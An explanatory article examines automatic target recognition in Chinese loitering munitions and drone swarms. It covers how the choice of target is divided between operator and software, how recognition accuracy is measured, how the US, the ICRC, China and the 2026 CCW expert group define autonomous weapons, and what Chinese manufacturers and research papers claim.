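# Automatic target recognition on Chinese loitering munitions and drone swarms

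## How a loitering munition finds its target, and where a person can choose

A loitering munition is an armed aircraft that flies over an area until a person or its own software chooses a target, then destroys itself when it hits that target. The Chinese term, 巡飞弹, sometimes appears in English as "patrol missile". Development goes back to the 1980s, and *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites research that found manufacturers in up to 24 countries. Some newer models carry automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to a class such as "tank" or "truck". Armies can launch many loitering munitions or small strike drones together as swarm munitions, which share information and divide tasks.

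Chinese institutes, manufacturers and state media say that such weapons can find, recognise and lock on to targets with their own cameras and computers. This can be true of a weapon for which a soldier marks a particular truck on a video feed and leaves the rest to the guidance system, and also of one that strikes a truck nobody on the launching side had seen beforehand. The same recognition software may run in both, so a claim about recognition does not show whether a person chose the target.

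### One attack, from launch to impact

A crew might send a munition towards a stretch of road where scouts have reported armoured vehicles. Before launch, the crew or the staff above it sets the area, the time in the air and the kinds of object the software should look for. Someone must also decide what the aircraft does after link loss, when jamming, distance or terrain cuts its radio connection to the operator. People make these choices even for highly automated weapons, and they are the only choices in the attack that do not depend on a working radio.

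The aircraft begins its search over the road. If the link holds, the crew watches the camera picture, knows roughly where the aircraft is, and can send it elsewhere or end the flight. But the camera shows only the strip of ground beneath it, so the crew will not see a school behind the next hill unless a map or a second aircraft shows it.

Detection and classification come next, usually so close together that the crew cannot tell them apart. Detection locates an object, and classification determines what kind of object it is. On a typical screen, both appear as a box around the object with a label and a score. The operator can compare the label with the picture and notice that the "tank" is a tractor. If the software misses an object, no box appears, and the operator can find it only by searching the raw picture without the software's help.

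A correct label is also not enough to show that a target is lawful. A crew that sees the label "truck" still doesn't know whether the truck carries shells or families. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarizes the rules of war as requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. An object class alone is not enough to meet these requirements.

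The software then nominates a target, meaning it proposes an attack on a particular object. If there are several candidates, it may rank them. At this step, the system can show an operator the proposed object and wait for them to accept or reject it. Otherwise, the software on the aircraft makes the top-ranked candidate the target without a separate decision.

After lock-on, the weapon keeps one object in its field of view and steers towards it without further commands. Lock-on follows the choice of target and works the same way whether a soldier marked the object or the weapon's own software ranked it first. If the link is up, the operator can see whether the weapon has locked on to the right object and can break the lock.

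The terminal phase, from the start of the attack run to impact, often lasts only seconds. Many manufacturers advertise what Bode and Watts call an "abort/wave-off" capability, which lets the crew stop the strike if conditions change. It works only while the crew receives video and the munition receives commands, and terrain is most likely to block both signals during a low, fast approach behind buildings or hills. The video ends at impact, so the crew needs another camera to learn what the munition hit.

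### Three ways to divide the choice

The simplest case is an operator-picked target, where a person marks one specific object and the weapon homes on it. Software may have drawn the person's attention to the object, and software holds the lock, but the person saw the object and chose it before lock-on.

With an operator-approved target, the machine proposes an object and a person accepts or rejects it before the attack. Bode and Watts report that most loitering munitions on the market in 2023 were advertised as working this way, with operators authorising strikes on targets the system had designated and watching the flight over a two-way datalink. They warn that open sources contain too little information to establish how good this control is in practice, and they suspect it can be "more nominal than meaningful", for example because operators may get into the habit of accepting.

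The Decoder describes a typical Ukrainian mission using software from the company Swarmer, in which a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two other drones carry explosives. The drones determine among themselves which of them attacks and when. The operator selects the target area and authorises an attack once the system has identified a target. On this description, much of the mission is automatic, but a person still approves the choice of target. Coordination within a swarm and target selection are separate functions, and a weapon can automate much of the first and little of the second.

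In the remaining arrangement, the operator-defined area, a person sets the area and the class of target, and the weapon selects the object to strike without the person knowing which it will be. This arrangement predates the current wave of AI. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition for attacking air defences. Bode and Watts note that many regard it as an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it can use force based on sensor data without human intervention. It is unclear whether any army has used it in that mode.

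Losing the radio link in mid-flight can change how much control a person has over the weapon. If the link fails after a person has approved a target, that person can no longer stop the attack, but the target was still a human choice. If it fails before approval, the aircraft can abandon the attack or choose a target itself. Advertising human approval is therefore incomplete unless the manufacturer also says which of these the aircraft will do.

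### A Swedish drone that chose for itself

A test in Sweden in the winter of 2026, which the press reported in September, is a small-scale example of a search within an operator-defined area. Tom's Hardware, in *Autonomous NATO strike drone…*, relays an account of it by the technology site Ars Technica. The Swedish AI company Scaleout Systems used a low-cost loitering munition from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. The drone searched, detected several possible targets and worked out their positions, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, so everything after the search took roughly two minutes.

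According to that article, people set the mission's parameters, a person pressed the button that started it, and a designated pilot stood by to take over, although the headline says that the drones "require no human input". *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. So the software picked the vehicle within limits that people had set.

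The standby pilot is the weakest of these safeguards, because he can take over a drone only if he can reach it by radio. The mission ran to its end without needing communication, which Scaleout presents as a strength against electronic warfare. A pilot can reach the drone in a test area on a clear channel, but he probably can't under electronic warfare. Human control is then limited to the map, the parameters and the button.

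The demonstration was run by a company with a commercial interest in the technology, and Tom's Hardware reports neither a procurement order from NATO nor combat use. NATO's innovation programme DIANA had given a Scaleout project 100,000 euros. One successful strike on one vehicle is not enough to calculate an error rate. Engineers assess errors with a small set of measures that appear in almost every paper and brochure about ATR.

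### What an accuracy figure measures

Researchers can test recognition software by running it on a set of images and comparing its output with the right answers. A hit is a real target that the software flagged, a miss is a real target it did not flag, and a false alarm is a flagged object that is not a target.

| Measure | In plain words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged objects that are real targets | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) |
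| Recall | Share of real targets that the software flagged | hits ÷ (hits + misses) |
| False-alarm rate | How often the software flags something that is not a target | false alarms ÷ number of images |
| Confidence threshold | The score *t* that an object must reach before the software flags it | flag if score ≥ *t* |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | One overall figure for all classes and all thresholds | (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + APₙ) ÷ *n* |

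If 1,000 images contain 100 tanks and the software flags 120 objects, 90 of them tanks, its precision is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. It also raises 30 false alarms, or 0.03 per image. With a higher confidence threshold, the software flags only objects that score very high. It might then flag 70 objects, 68 of them tanks, which raises precision to 97% and lowers recall to 68%. The software itself is no better, but the new setting leads to fewer wrong strikes and more missed tanks. In an operator-defined area, this setting is among the most consequential choices a person makes, and he makes it before seeing any of the objects.

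Mean average precision (mAP) combines results from every threshold instead of relying on one. For each class, such as tanks, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold. The area under that curve is the average precision (AP in the table), and the mean over all *n* classes is the mAP. Researchers must also define when a box counts as a hit. Usually, the area shared by the software's box and the correct box must be at least half of the total area the two cover. A stricter variant averages over a range of tighter limits and gives a much lower number for the same software. Two mAP figures are comparable only if the images and the overlap rule are the same. False-alarm rates are likewise comparable only if they are calculated the same way, since some papers divide false alarms by the number of flagged objects, which gives 100% minus precision, instead of by the number of images.

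Precision also has the weakness of depending on how common real targets are, which matters more for weapons than for most uses of the technology. A program that flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles would score 950 hits and 10 false alarms on a test set with 1,000 of each, a precision of 99%. The same program, sent over a district with 20 tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, would flag 19 tanks and 20 other vehicles, a precision of 49%. More than half of the objects it proposed to attack would be the wrong ones, although it would be just as good at telling tanks from other vehicles. Chinese papers report many kinds of accuracy figures, and this arithmetic applies to all of them.

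### Semi-autonomous or autonomous

An operator with a screen can catch some of those 20 wrong vehicles, unlike one who has only drawn an area. Officials and lawyers try to distinguish the two cases with the words "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous", and most of their definitions depend on the meaning of the verb "select".

The 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, even if software finds and tracks the candidates and guides the weapon to its target.

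A 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a general "target profile". In the ICRC's view, the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

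China has submitted two papers on autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which states discuss such weapons in Geneva. The 2018 paper listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, no human intervention or control during the entire task, no possibility of termination, indiscriminate effect, and an ability to learn and develop beyond human expectations. The 2022 paper applied those features only to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a category of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous if people can suspend them at any time and their use respects the laws of war.

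The Swedish drone is autonomous under the American and ICRC definitions because it picked one vehicle out of several candidates with no further input. It falls far short of China's 2018 criteria because a person could end the mission and nothing suggests that it struck regardless of target. A Chinese official could therefore say in good faith that a munition that chooses its own tanks within a set area is not a lethal autonomous weapon, and an American official could disagree in equally good faith.

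Labels also differ for less political reasons. Many modern weapons have more than one mode, so the same airframe can either home in on a target an operator has picked or hunt for targets within an area. A manufacturer describing the first mode will call the weapon "semi-autonomous". The American definition encourages this because it depends on whether the weapon's makers intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. That intention is hard to check from outside, and a software update can change it.

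An operator can also select a group of targets. If the order is to attack "the column that our scouts saw at the bridge", the operator has selected a specific group, and the software decides only which vehicle in it to hit. An order to attack "any tank in these forty square kilometres" describes a class of target instead. Most people would draw the line somewhere between these two orders, but the American directive does not define how specific a "specific target group" has to be.

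### What Geneva settled in 2026

Delegates to the convention spent much of three years on this line. Their group of governmental experts worked from a draft known as the rolling text. The version in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It added that a weapon does not fall outside the definition just because a human operator sets the parameters of the target. An earlier draft had only "select and engage". "Identify" was among the most contested points of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from a disarmament group. The word matters because, if a weapon must perform all three functions to count, a state can keep it outside the definition by leaving any one of them to a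 person.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how he read the key paragraph, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. He said the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to base it on the purpose or primary function of the design. He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class. A specific group, he said, is one that the people who plan or carry out the attack have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the system still falls under the characterisation.

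On that reading, a munition that hunts within an operator-defined area is a lethal autonomous weapon, whatever its manufacturer calls it. Because the test is capability, a munition that can hunt this way would seem to count even when its crew marks every target by hand. This is nearly the reverse of the American approach, which relies on intention. The reading is the chair's understanding, however, not a treaty. Turkey said at the same meeting that the report's references to human control do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

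The ICRC had called the draft characterisation "workable and principled" a month earlier, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A person watching the bus might notice the change, but the bus would still match the weapon's target profile. The ICRC also wanted a ban on weapons whose target profile represents people, which the draft did not include.

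The question then passed to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from a month earlier, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

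Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries want binding rules fairly soon. It names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents but does not list China. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China's delegate to the preparatory meeting in September welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but did not say where China would draw the line between a weapon that a person aims and one that selects its own targets. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can hold up a binding definition when the two years run out in 2028.

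## What Chinese manufacturers say their export weapons can do

Chinese companies have for years marketed weapons as "autonomous" or "intelligent" at trade fairs in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Zhuhai, although talks in Geneva have not settled on a definition of autonomous weapons. The product with the best claim to choosing its own target is of a type that dates from the 1980s and does not need a camera.

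### Drones that home on radar

An anti-radiation drone is a loitering munition that detects radar signals and dives at their source. In 2017 CATIC, the sales arm of the state aircraft maker AVIC, showed one called the ASN-301 at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Israel Defense's *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition* compares it with the Israeli Harpy, which also weighs 135 kg. According to CATIC, the ASN-301 flies for four hours, covers radar frequencies from 2 to 16 gigahertz and can detect a radar 25 km away. Army Recognition's *Defense industry of China unveils ASN-301 anti-radiation UAS* (2017) says it can work fully autonomously or under a remote operator, but does not explain what the operator would control.

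*Development and prospect of anti-radiation unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2024) gives a fuller account of this class of weapon. Its lead author works at Xi'an ASN Technology Group, whose initials appear in the name ASN-301. The article does not mention the ASN-301, so it is a builder's description of the type in general. It rejects the term 巡飞弹 (loitering munition) for these drones, on the grounds that a loitering munition may carry a camera, scout and assess damage, while an anti-radiation drone works only against targets that transmit.

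Before launch, the crew loads the flight path, the search area and the characteristics of the targets. The engineers describe the drone as "fire and forget" after that. It flies to the area and circles, searching for radar signals. When it detects a matching radar, it attacks at once, and if it detects several, it can attack the one with the highest priority first. If the radar stops transmitting early in the dive, the drone climbs back up and resumes its search. If the drone is already lower, it continues towards the radar's stored position. If no target transmits before its time runs out, it flies a set route and destroys itself.

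No person picks the individual emitter at any point in this sequence, and the reason is the weapon's purpose. Zhu and colleagues contrast it with the anti-radiation missile, which has the same basic function. An aircraft crew finds and confirms a radar before firing the missile, which threatens that one radar for a few minutes at most. The drone threatens every radar in its area until its fuel runs out. Its main purpose is to make radar crews afraid to switch on, and the engineers treat destroying a radar as a bonus. If the drone needed permission for each attack, it would presumably frighten crews less, since a radar may transmit only briefly and the drone may be too far away for reliable radio contact.

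The same engineers say that Israel's later Harop has a "human in the loop", meaning an operator on the ground can change its route and target over a datalink at any time. They present this as a difference between two products, so their description of fire-and-forget drones is unlikely to be loose wording.

As described, an anti-radiation drone works within an area the operator defines. Under the interpretation the chair gave in Geneva in September 2026, it is a lethal autonomous weapon because people name only a category of target. It also comes closer to meeting China's 2018 criteria than the Swedish drone did. If the crew cannot communicate with the drone after launch, nobody intervenes during the task or can end it. The drone still lacks two of the five features in those criteria, because it attacks selectively and does not learn beyond what its makers expect.

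A radar signal is a narrower cue than a camera image. Software that looks for trucks in camera images has to distinguish them from every tractor, bus and delivery van in view, and even a correct identification doesn't show what the truck is carrying. Few civilian objects transmit radar. A district with 2,000 ordinary vehicles might contain two or three radars, so a drone looking for radar signals has far fewer chances to produce the false positives that sharply reduce precision when real targets are rare. A transmission is also evidence of what a machine is doing at that moment, which a vehicle's outline doesn't provide.

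Homing on radar signals still leaves civilians at risk. Airport, weather and ship radars also transmit between 2 and 16 gigahertz, so much depends on the target characteristics that the crew loads, which no brochure gives. The receiver also can't detect what is near the radar, such as a clinic, and Army Recognition gives the ASN-301's warhead some 7,000 fragments and a destructive range of 20 metres. Zhu and colleagues add that the same type of aircraft, with a different receiver, can attack communications equipment and satellite ground stations. Radio transmitters are much more common in civilian life than search radars, so homing on their signals does much less to limit attacks to military targets.

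The engineers want AI to do more, and expect it to rank targets, make decisions during the attack and switch targets as the signals change. But they concede that, despite many published papers on autonomous and swarm control, quite a few engineering problems remain before those methods work in this kind of weapon. That admission deserves more weight than the forecast because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

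There is little evidence from the field. The state broadcaster CCTV showed a Chinese command firing a delta-winged munition that it did not identify, and the defence publisher Janes thought from its shape that it might be an updated ASN-301. Army Recognition's *China upgrades FAW MV3 trucks to deploy advanced ASN-301 loitering munitions* reports that exhibitors showed the weapon in Riyadh in 2024, and that it is also called the Norinco JWS-01 and Feilong 300A. But Army Recognition's *China tests ASN-301 anti-radar drone*, on a 2025 test, still describes exports as possible "if authorized", eight years after the weapon was unveiled in Abu Dhabi. Film of a firing would not show what selected the target, so for this class the engineers' own account is better evidence.

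### Ziyan's helicopters and the American warning

The most widely repeated claim about Chinese autonomous weapons came from the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, who told a conference in Washington in November 2019 that arms makers in China were offering drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including "lethal targeted strikes" (*Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). He named no company or model.

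Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) reported the news under a headline about China exporting killer robots to the Middle East, which the transcript does not quite support. Esper mentioned the Middle East in a sentence about the Chinese government's exports of advanced military drones in general. His next sentence, on full autonomy, gave no destination. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) noted that Esper clearly stressed the word "advertised", and took this as a sign that he doubted the makers' claims.

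Defense One gave the company Ziyan as an example of what he meant. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, also thought he probably had Ziyan in mind. The company, based in Zhuhai, makes small unmanned helicopters called Blowfish and can fit them with machine guns, grenade launchers or mortar shells.

In February 2019 Gregory Allen published a paper on Chinese views of AI for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and told The Verge that Ziyan's Blowfish A2 was advertised as capable of "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes". By November, Defense One reports, Allen was chief of strategy and communications at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His wording is close enough to the secretary's to suggest, though not prove, that the secretary was passing on Allen's reading of one company's sales material. If so, two apparently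 independent American statements rest on the same advertisement.

Defense One quotes Ziyan's text for the newer Blowfish A3, which "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", listed as "fixed-point timing detection", "fixed-range reconnaissance" and "targeted precision strikes". Ziyan did include strikes among the autonomous missions, so Esper's summary was fair to the advertisement. But the English reads like a literal translation, and the first two items suggest a place or area that somebody has set beforehand. A drone can strike a preset point autonomously with good navigation and no target recognition. Ziyan's description fits both that kind of drone and one that finds its own targets.

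In a longer statement in May 2019, reported in Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019), Ziyan said up to ten helicopters can take off at the push of a button, avoid one another and find their way to "their designated target". "Once they receive an order to attack", they engage it autonomously and in coordination, then fly home and land. Some may drop mortar shells while others fire grenades or crash into the target.

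In that account, a person designates the target and then orders the attack, and the helicopters operate autonomously after that. This is closest to an operator-picked target, although "target" is ambiguous. If it means a single vehicle, the swarm doesn't choose what to attack. But it could also mean an enemy position with six vehicles in it. The helicopters may then divide the vehicles among themselves, in which case a person has selected the group and software decides which helicopter attacks which vehicle.

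Ziyan also claims that its Blowfish A3 helicopter can recognize targets. According to an Army Recognition article, its "reconnaissance aiming" function can detect, identify and track a moving target and calculate its position, speed and path. These steps lead up to a nomination, but Ziyan does not claim in the article that the helicopter then chooses which tracked object to attack.

According to Army Recognition, Ziyan's helicopters keep formation by communicating with each other, so they can still fly together and avoid collisions after losing contact with the ground station. The company's description does not cover whether a formation that has lost its operator may still attack, which matters more to a buyer's lawyers. A formation could plausibly lose the control link, since Ziyan gives its range as 30 km.

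Ziyan's sales record is also less dramatic than the headlines. Shephard Media's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* reports that Wu Xiaozhen, Ziyan's overseas project director, told the news agency AFP at an arms fair that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks. *MAKS 2019* (Genty-Boudry, 2019) cites a company spokesperson as saying that the military version should soon begin deployment with Emirati forces. Both accounts come from Ziyan. *PLAGF's Tibet Military District orders new VTOL UAVs, says report* (Dominguez) describes an order by the Chinese army's Tibet district for vertical take-off drones, for uses that included border surveillance, and carries a photograph of an armed Blowfish A2. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Blowfish A4 unmanned helicopter* now presents the latest model as a machine for surveillance, mapping and cargo.

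The American warning still has some basis because, as Breaking Defense pointed out, an indiscriminate weapon is easier to build than one that distinguishes between targets. Software that reacts to anything of human size and body temperature is far simpler than software that tells a fighter from a civilian, and a drone that fires without human approval needs no secure long-range link. Ziyan could therefore have exaggerated how sophisticated its helicopters were and still have sold a weapon that an irresponsible customer could let attack indiscriminately.

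### Munitions that carry a camera

Camera-guided munitions make it hardest to tell how the operator and the weapon divide the choice of target, because the same video feed can be used in any of the three arrangements. The best-known Chinese example is the CH-901, a tube-launched munition of about 9 kg from the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC). The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, took a display at Beijing's Military Museum as a sign that the Chinese army has it in service.

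Its variant, the FH-901, hits and destroys a tank in a video that CASC played at a Beijing forum in September 2022. Asia Times describes the munition as "guided by its controllers" on its way to the target, which would mean an operator picked the target. Majumdar (2022), reporting on the same video for Janes, adds that aircraft, including larger drones, can also launch the munition.

The phrase about controllers is a journalist's description of a promotional film. It could mean that a soldier steered the weapon all the way to impact, or that a soldier marked the tank and the weapon then locked on and guided itself. A more basic problem with such films is that a live-fire range usually holds one obvious tank, placed there by the people filming. Neither the crew nor the software has to choose between targets, so a hit would look much the same whether a soldier steered the weapon, a soldier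 marked the tank, or the software picked it.

*China developing long-range loitering munition*, by Kadidal and Udoshi, reports that CASC's drone subsidiary, Aerospace CH UAV, announced on Weibo a new munition derived from its AR series of air-launched missiles. The company promised "super long-range" and "a number of new functions" but released no picture. The AR series already includes the AR-3, a missile that loiters and attacks radars. According to Chinese media, it also includes the AR-10 and AR-20, portable infantry munitions with ranges of 40 to 60 km.

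In *China's CH UAV firm is developing a new "loitering" munitions*, Osborn quotes the Global Times as writing that the new weapon can carry out missions "either independently or collaborating with other weapons and systems". Because "independently" is contrasted with "collaborating", it means that the munition can operate without other weapons. The sentence contains no information about whether a person or the munition picks the target. Osborn interpreted "collaborating" as an attempt to copy Golden Horde, an American programme in which bombs exchange data and adjust course in flight, but admitted that he could not tell what the Chinese term covered.

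The announcement also says the company wants the munition to strike "time-sensitive" targets, meaning ones that will soon move or disappear, at very long range. Longer range makes the radio link harder to keep, and a fleeting target gives an operator less time to look. The planned tasks include relaying communications, so the designers may mean to keep people connected, but they may equally intend the munition to carry on without them. The range alone doesn't establish which they intend, but it gives a buyer reason to ask.

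At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the state-owned arms maker Norinco exhibited an "Intelligent Precision Strike System". The software sends out drones, builds a model of the battlefield from the data they collect, tracks targets, draws up strike plans and passes firing data to the weapons. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, a video at the company's booth presented almost all of this as autonomous, but not the command to fire. The Chinese army had used the system in a recent exercise.

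This is the closest any of these companies comes to describing a target approved by an operator. The machine finds and proposes targets, and a person gives the order to fire. But an order may cover one vehicle or a plan with a dozen targets, and a commander who approves a whole plan may not have looked at each target. Neither the booth video nor the reports of the exercise make this clear. The human role is also much larger than Zeng Yi, a senior Norinco executive, predicted in 2018. Defense One's 2019 article quotes his prediction that on future battlefields "there will be no people fighting", perhaps as early as 2025.

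Newer products have kept coming, and most arrive with even less explanation. Shephard Media's *IDEX 2025* (2025) lists several that Chinese companies brought to Abu Dhabi:

- the Sunflower 200 from COBTec, which looks like Iran's Shahed-136;
- COBTec's H13, a tube-launched munition of 3.5 kg with a radius of 30 km, much like the Israeli Hero-30;
- Norinco's FL60A, also apparently tube-launched, and its CR3A "Dark Swarm", a small rotor drone that drops up to six grenades.

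CASC's FH-901 was also there, more than two years after its film. In March 2026 the Swarm-2 launch vehicle became the most visible product of this kind.

The Sunflower 200 may not use target recognition. The sign beside it advertised a navigation system. The basic Shahed-136 flies to coordinates that a planner has entered, and if the Sunflower works the same way, it hits whatever is at the place a person chose. The name "Dark Swarm" implies at most that the aircraft coordinate with each other, and an operator may still choose where the six grenades fall.

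### Where the brochures give out

In this section, "autonomous" and "intelligent" have referred to at least three different abilities: flying (Ziyan's formations), recognising (its tracking function) and attacking (the ASN-301 type). A company can truthfully use either word for any one of these. Kania observes that Chinese military writers prefer "AI weapon" or "intelligentized weapon" (智能化武器) to "autonomous weapon" (自主武器), and that some of them rank systems by "levels of intelligence". This usage emphasises how intelligent the weapon is, whereas the American and Red Cross definitions depend on whether a person intervenes. Translating both Chinese terms as "autonomous" hides this difference.

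By 2011, the Chinese military's dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence, as of 2020, that the armed forces had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition. She also warned that outsiders cannot judge a drone's autonomy from its appearance, and that China's disclosures may include deliberate misdirection. In 2023, Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from manufacturers in several countries, including China, and found references to AI technologies for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Much has changed since then, and Norinco's system is one example, but the finding suggests that for most of the period in which Chinese companies were advertising "intelligent" weapons, there was little public evidence of what the intelligence consisted of.

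Sellers also have reason to overstate the machine's role when they want to impress a general, and the person's role when they face a procurement lawyer. Norinco's remark about the command to fire could be an accurate account of its software or a line chosen for a video that foreign delegations will watch. Some errors are simply careless. Army Recognition gives the weight of the Blowfish A3 as 12 kg, and Genty-Boudry gives it as 38 kg. *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (Global Times, 2019) reported Ziyan's figures for the older A2 as a maximum take-off weight of 38 kg and a payload of 12 kg, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. Similar errors could also confuse "approves" with "selects" in accounts of the operator's role.

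An exported munition may also differ from the one shown at a fair, depending on the buyer. "Different weapons can be installed, whatever the customer wants," Ziyan's director told AFP. She was talking about guns, but software is easier to change than a gun mount. A buyer's army may also switch on a different mode or give its crews different orders. For the camera-guided munitions described here, the makers' published claims leave out what happens after link loss and include almost nothing about error rates, though researchers do publish error figures.

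## What Chinese papers report as recognition accuracy

*Giving Precision Munitions 'Eyes' and a 'Brain'* (Barker, 2021) collects an early sample of Chinese researchers' accuracy figures for English-language readers. Barker was then a research intern at the US National Defense University, and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published the article. It is now mainly of historical interest because many newer versions of the detection software it describes have come out since.

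### Barker's sixteen papers

Barker searched the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journal articles and theses, for work on deep learning, in which software learns patterns from example images instead of following rules that engineers write. By his rough count, the number of papers applying it to "military target recognition" (军事目标识别) grew by an average of 20% from 2016 to 2019. He selected 16 of them, choosing the most cited where he could. He acknowledged that academic publishing is slow, so many valuable recent articles had no citations yet. His sample therefore leans towards older software. Four of the items in his notes are master's theses.

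Many of the researchers said openly that they wanted to help build intelligent precision munitions. Barker reports that their software correctly identified military equipment more than 85% of the time. Their two most commonly used detectors scored above 80%, but did worse on small or closely packed objects. Barker doesn't specify whether these percentages measure precision, recall or something else.

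The best-known kind of target in his survey is the American military aircraft. One group trained its software on satellite and aerial images to recognise these aircraft parked on runways alongside civilian ones, and reached about 92% accuracy. Including civilian aircraft makes this a more useful test than one with tanks alone. But a parked aircraft is large, has a standard outline and stands on bare concrete at a place already on the map. The group was also working on long-range reconnaissance, where an analyst has time to re-examine a doubtful image.

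A 2020 dissertation went beyond recognition to threat ranking, the step just before a weapon nominates a target. Its author wrote software that sorted objects by type, distance, mobility and capacity to attack, then ranked them by threat. Average accuracy was in the low 90s. Threat has no objective measure, so the figure presumably shows how often the software agreed with a ranking the author had set beforehand. The software applied the author's judgment of what is dangerous to objects the author had never seen.

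Many of the researchers called deep learning "immature", and they often pointed out that combat brings difficulties their tests might not reflect. They also had too few images. Pictures of military vehicles in realistic settings are much rarer on the internet than pictures of cars and cats, and a master's student in military engineering found that even an internal military database lacked "enough quantity and types of targets". He added public images and labelled them by hand. Barker describes deep learning as "unsupervised", which would make labels unnecessary, but the detectors in these papers learn from images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. The shortage of labelled military images was therefore a more basic obstacle than his description implies.

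Barker concluded from the papers that "significant obstacles" remained before the Chinese military could use AI to guide precision munitions. He also warned, as his own forecast, that the military might soon field "fire and forget" munitions that loiter and assess targets independently. He didn't link any of the accuracy figures to a munition in flight.

### The 2026 review

A later review, *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms* (Huang, Zhang and Weng, 2025), allows a comparison over roughly five years. It surveys software that recognises targets through ordinary and infrared cameras on aircraft. It went online in November 2025 and appeared in a 2026 issue of *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, a Chinese aerospace journal. The authors' affiliations include Beihang University in Beijing, which specialises in aerospace.

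Huang and colleagues' assessment resembles the one in Barker's sources. They write that performance in complex battlefield environments "still faces numerous challenges", and they list robustness, processing speed and learning from few examples as problems for future work. Scores on test images had risen in the meantime, but researchers were still unwilling to treat them as evidence of battlefield performance.

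The review compares Chinese work with foreign work, mainly American. It credits Chinese groups with strong engineering in adapting existing detectors, shrinking them to run on small onboard computers, and building custom software for particular targets such as aircraft carriers and fighters. Chinese groups also bring products into use quickly, and civilian jobs such as inspecting power lines give them practice that may help military versions mature. The review credits foreign groups with original ideas, mature technology and better integration into whole systems. Barker noted in 2021 that Chinese researchers depended on foreign detectors. That dependence has since weakened in places, and some Chinese groups now start from a detector by the Chinese company Baidu.

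Huang and colleagues write that Chinese groups have large collections of aerial and satellite images and many hand-made labels, but that the labels vary in quality and consistency. Poor labels impair the software's training and, if the same people labelled the test images, also distort its measured accuracy. According to the review, American groups make up for the lack of real military images with realistic simulated ones.

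The review's comparison mentions a human operator only on the foreign side, where it says developers stress a "human in the loop" who makes the final confirmation and can intervene. The omission on the Chinese side is too little evidence to conclude that Chinese weapons do without an operator. The review compares technical approaches, not rules for the use of force, and it puts the human role under system integration, where it rates American work as stronger. A Chinese weapon that used the software might well have an operator. The omission does suggest that the review's authors did not regard human confirmation as a distinguishing feature of Chinese recognition research.

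Miao, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences write early in *A Review of UAV Vision Technologies for Intelligent Combat Scenarios* (2024) that drones can automatically identify tanks, warships and missile launchers with "a very high recognition accuracy". Later they list "insufficient accuracy", slow processing and "limited generalization capability" among the weaknesses of current systems, and they describe visual detection for intelligent combat as still at the stage of "preliminary exploration". They don't explain how both assessments can be true. The high accuracy probably refers to test images and the weaknesses to missions, because limited generalisation means that software does worse on pictures unlike those it learned from.

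### Tanks, turrets and soldiers

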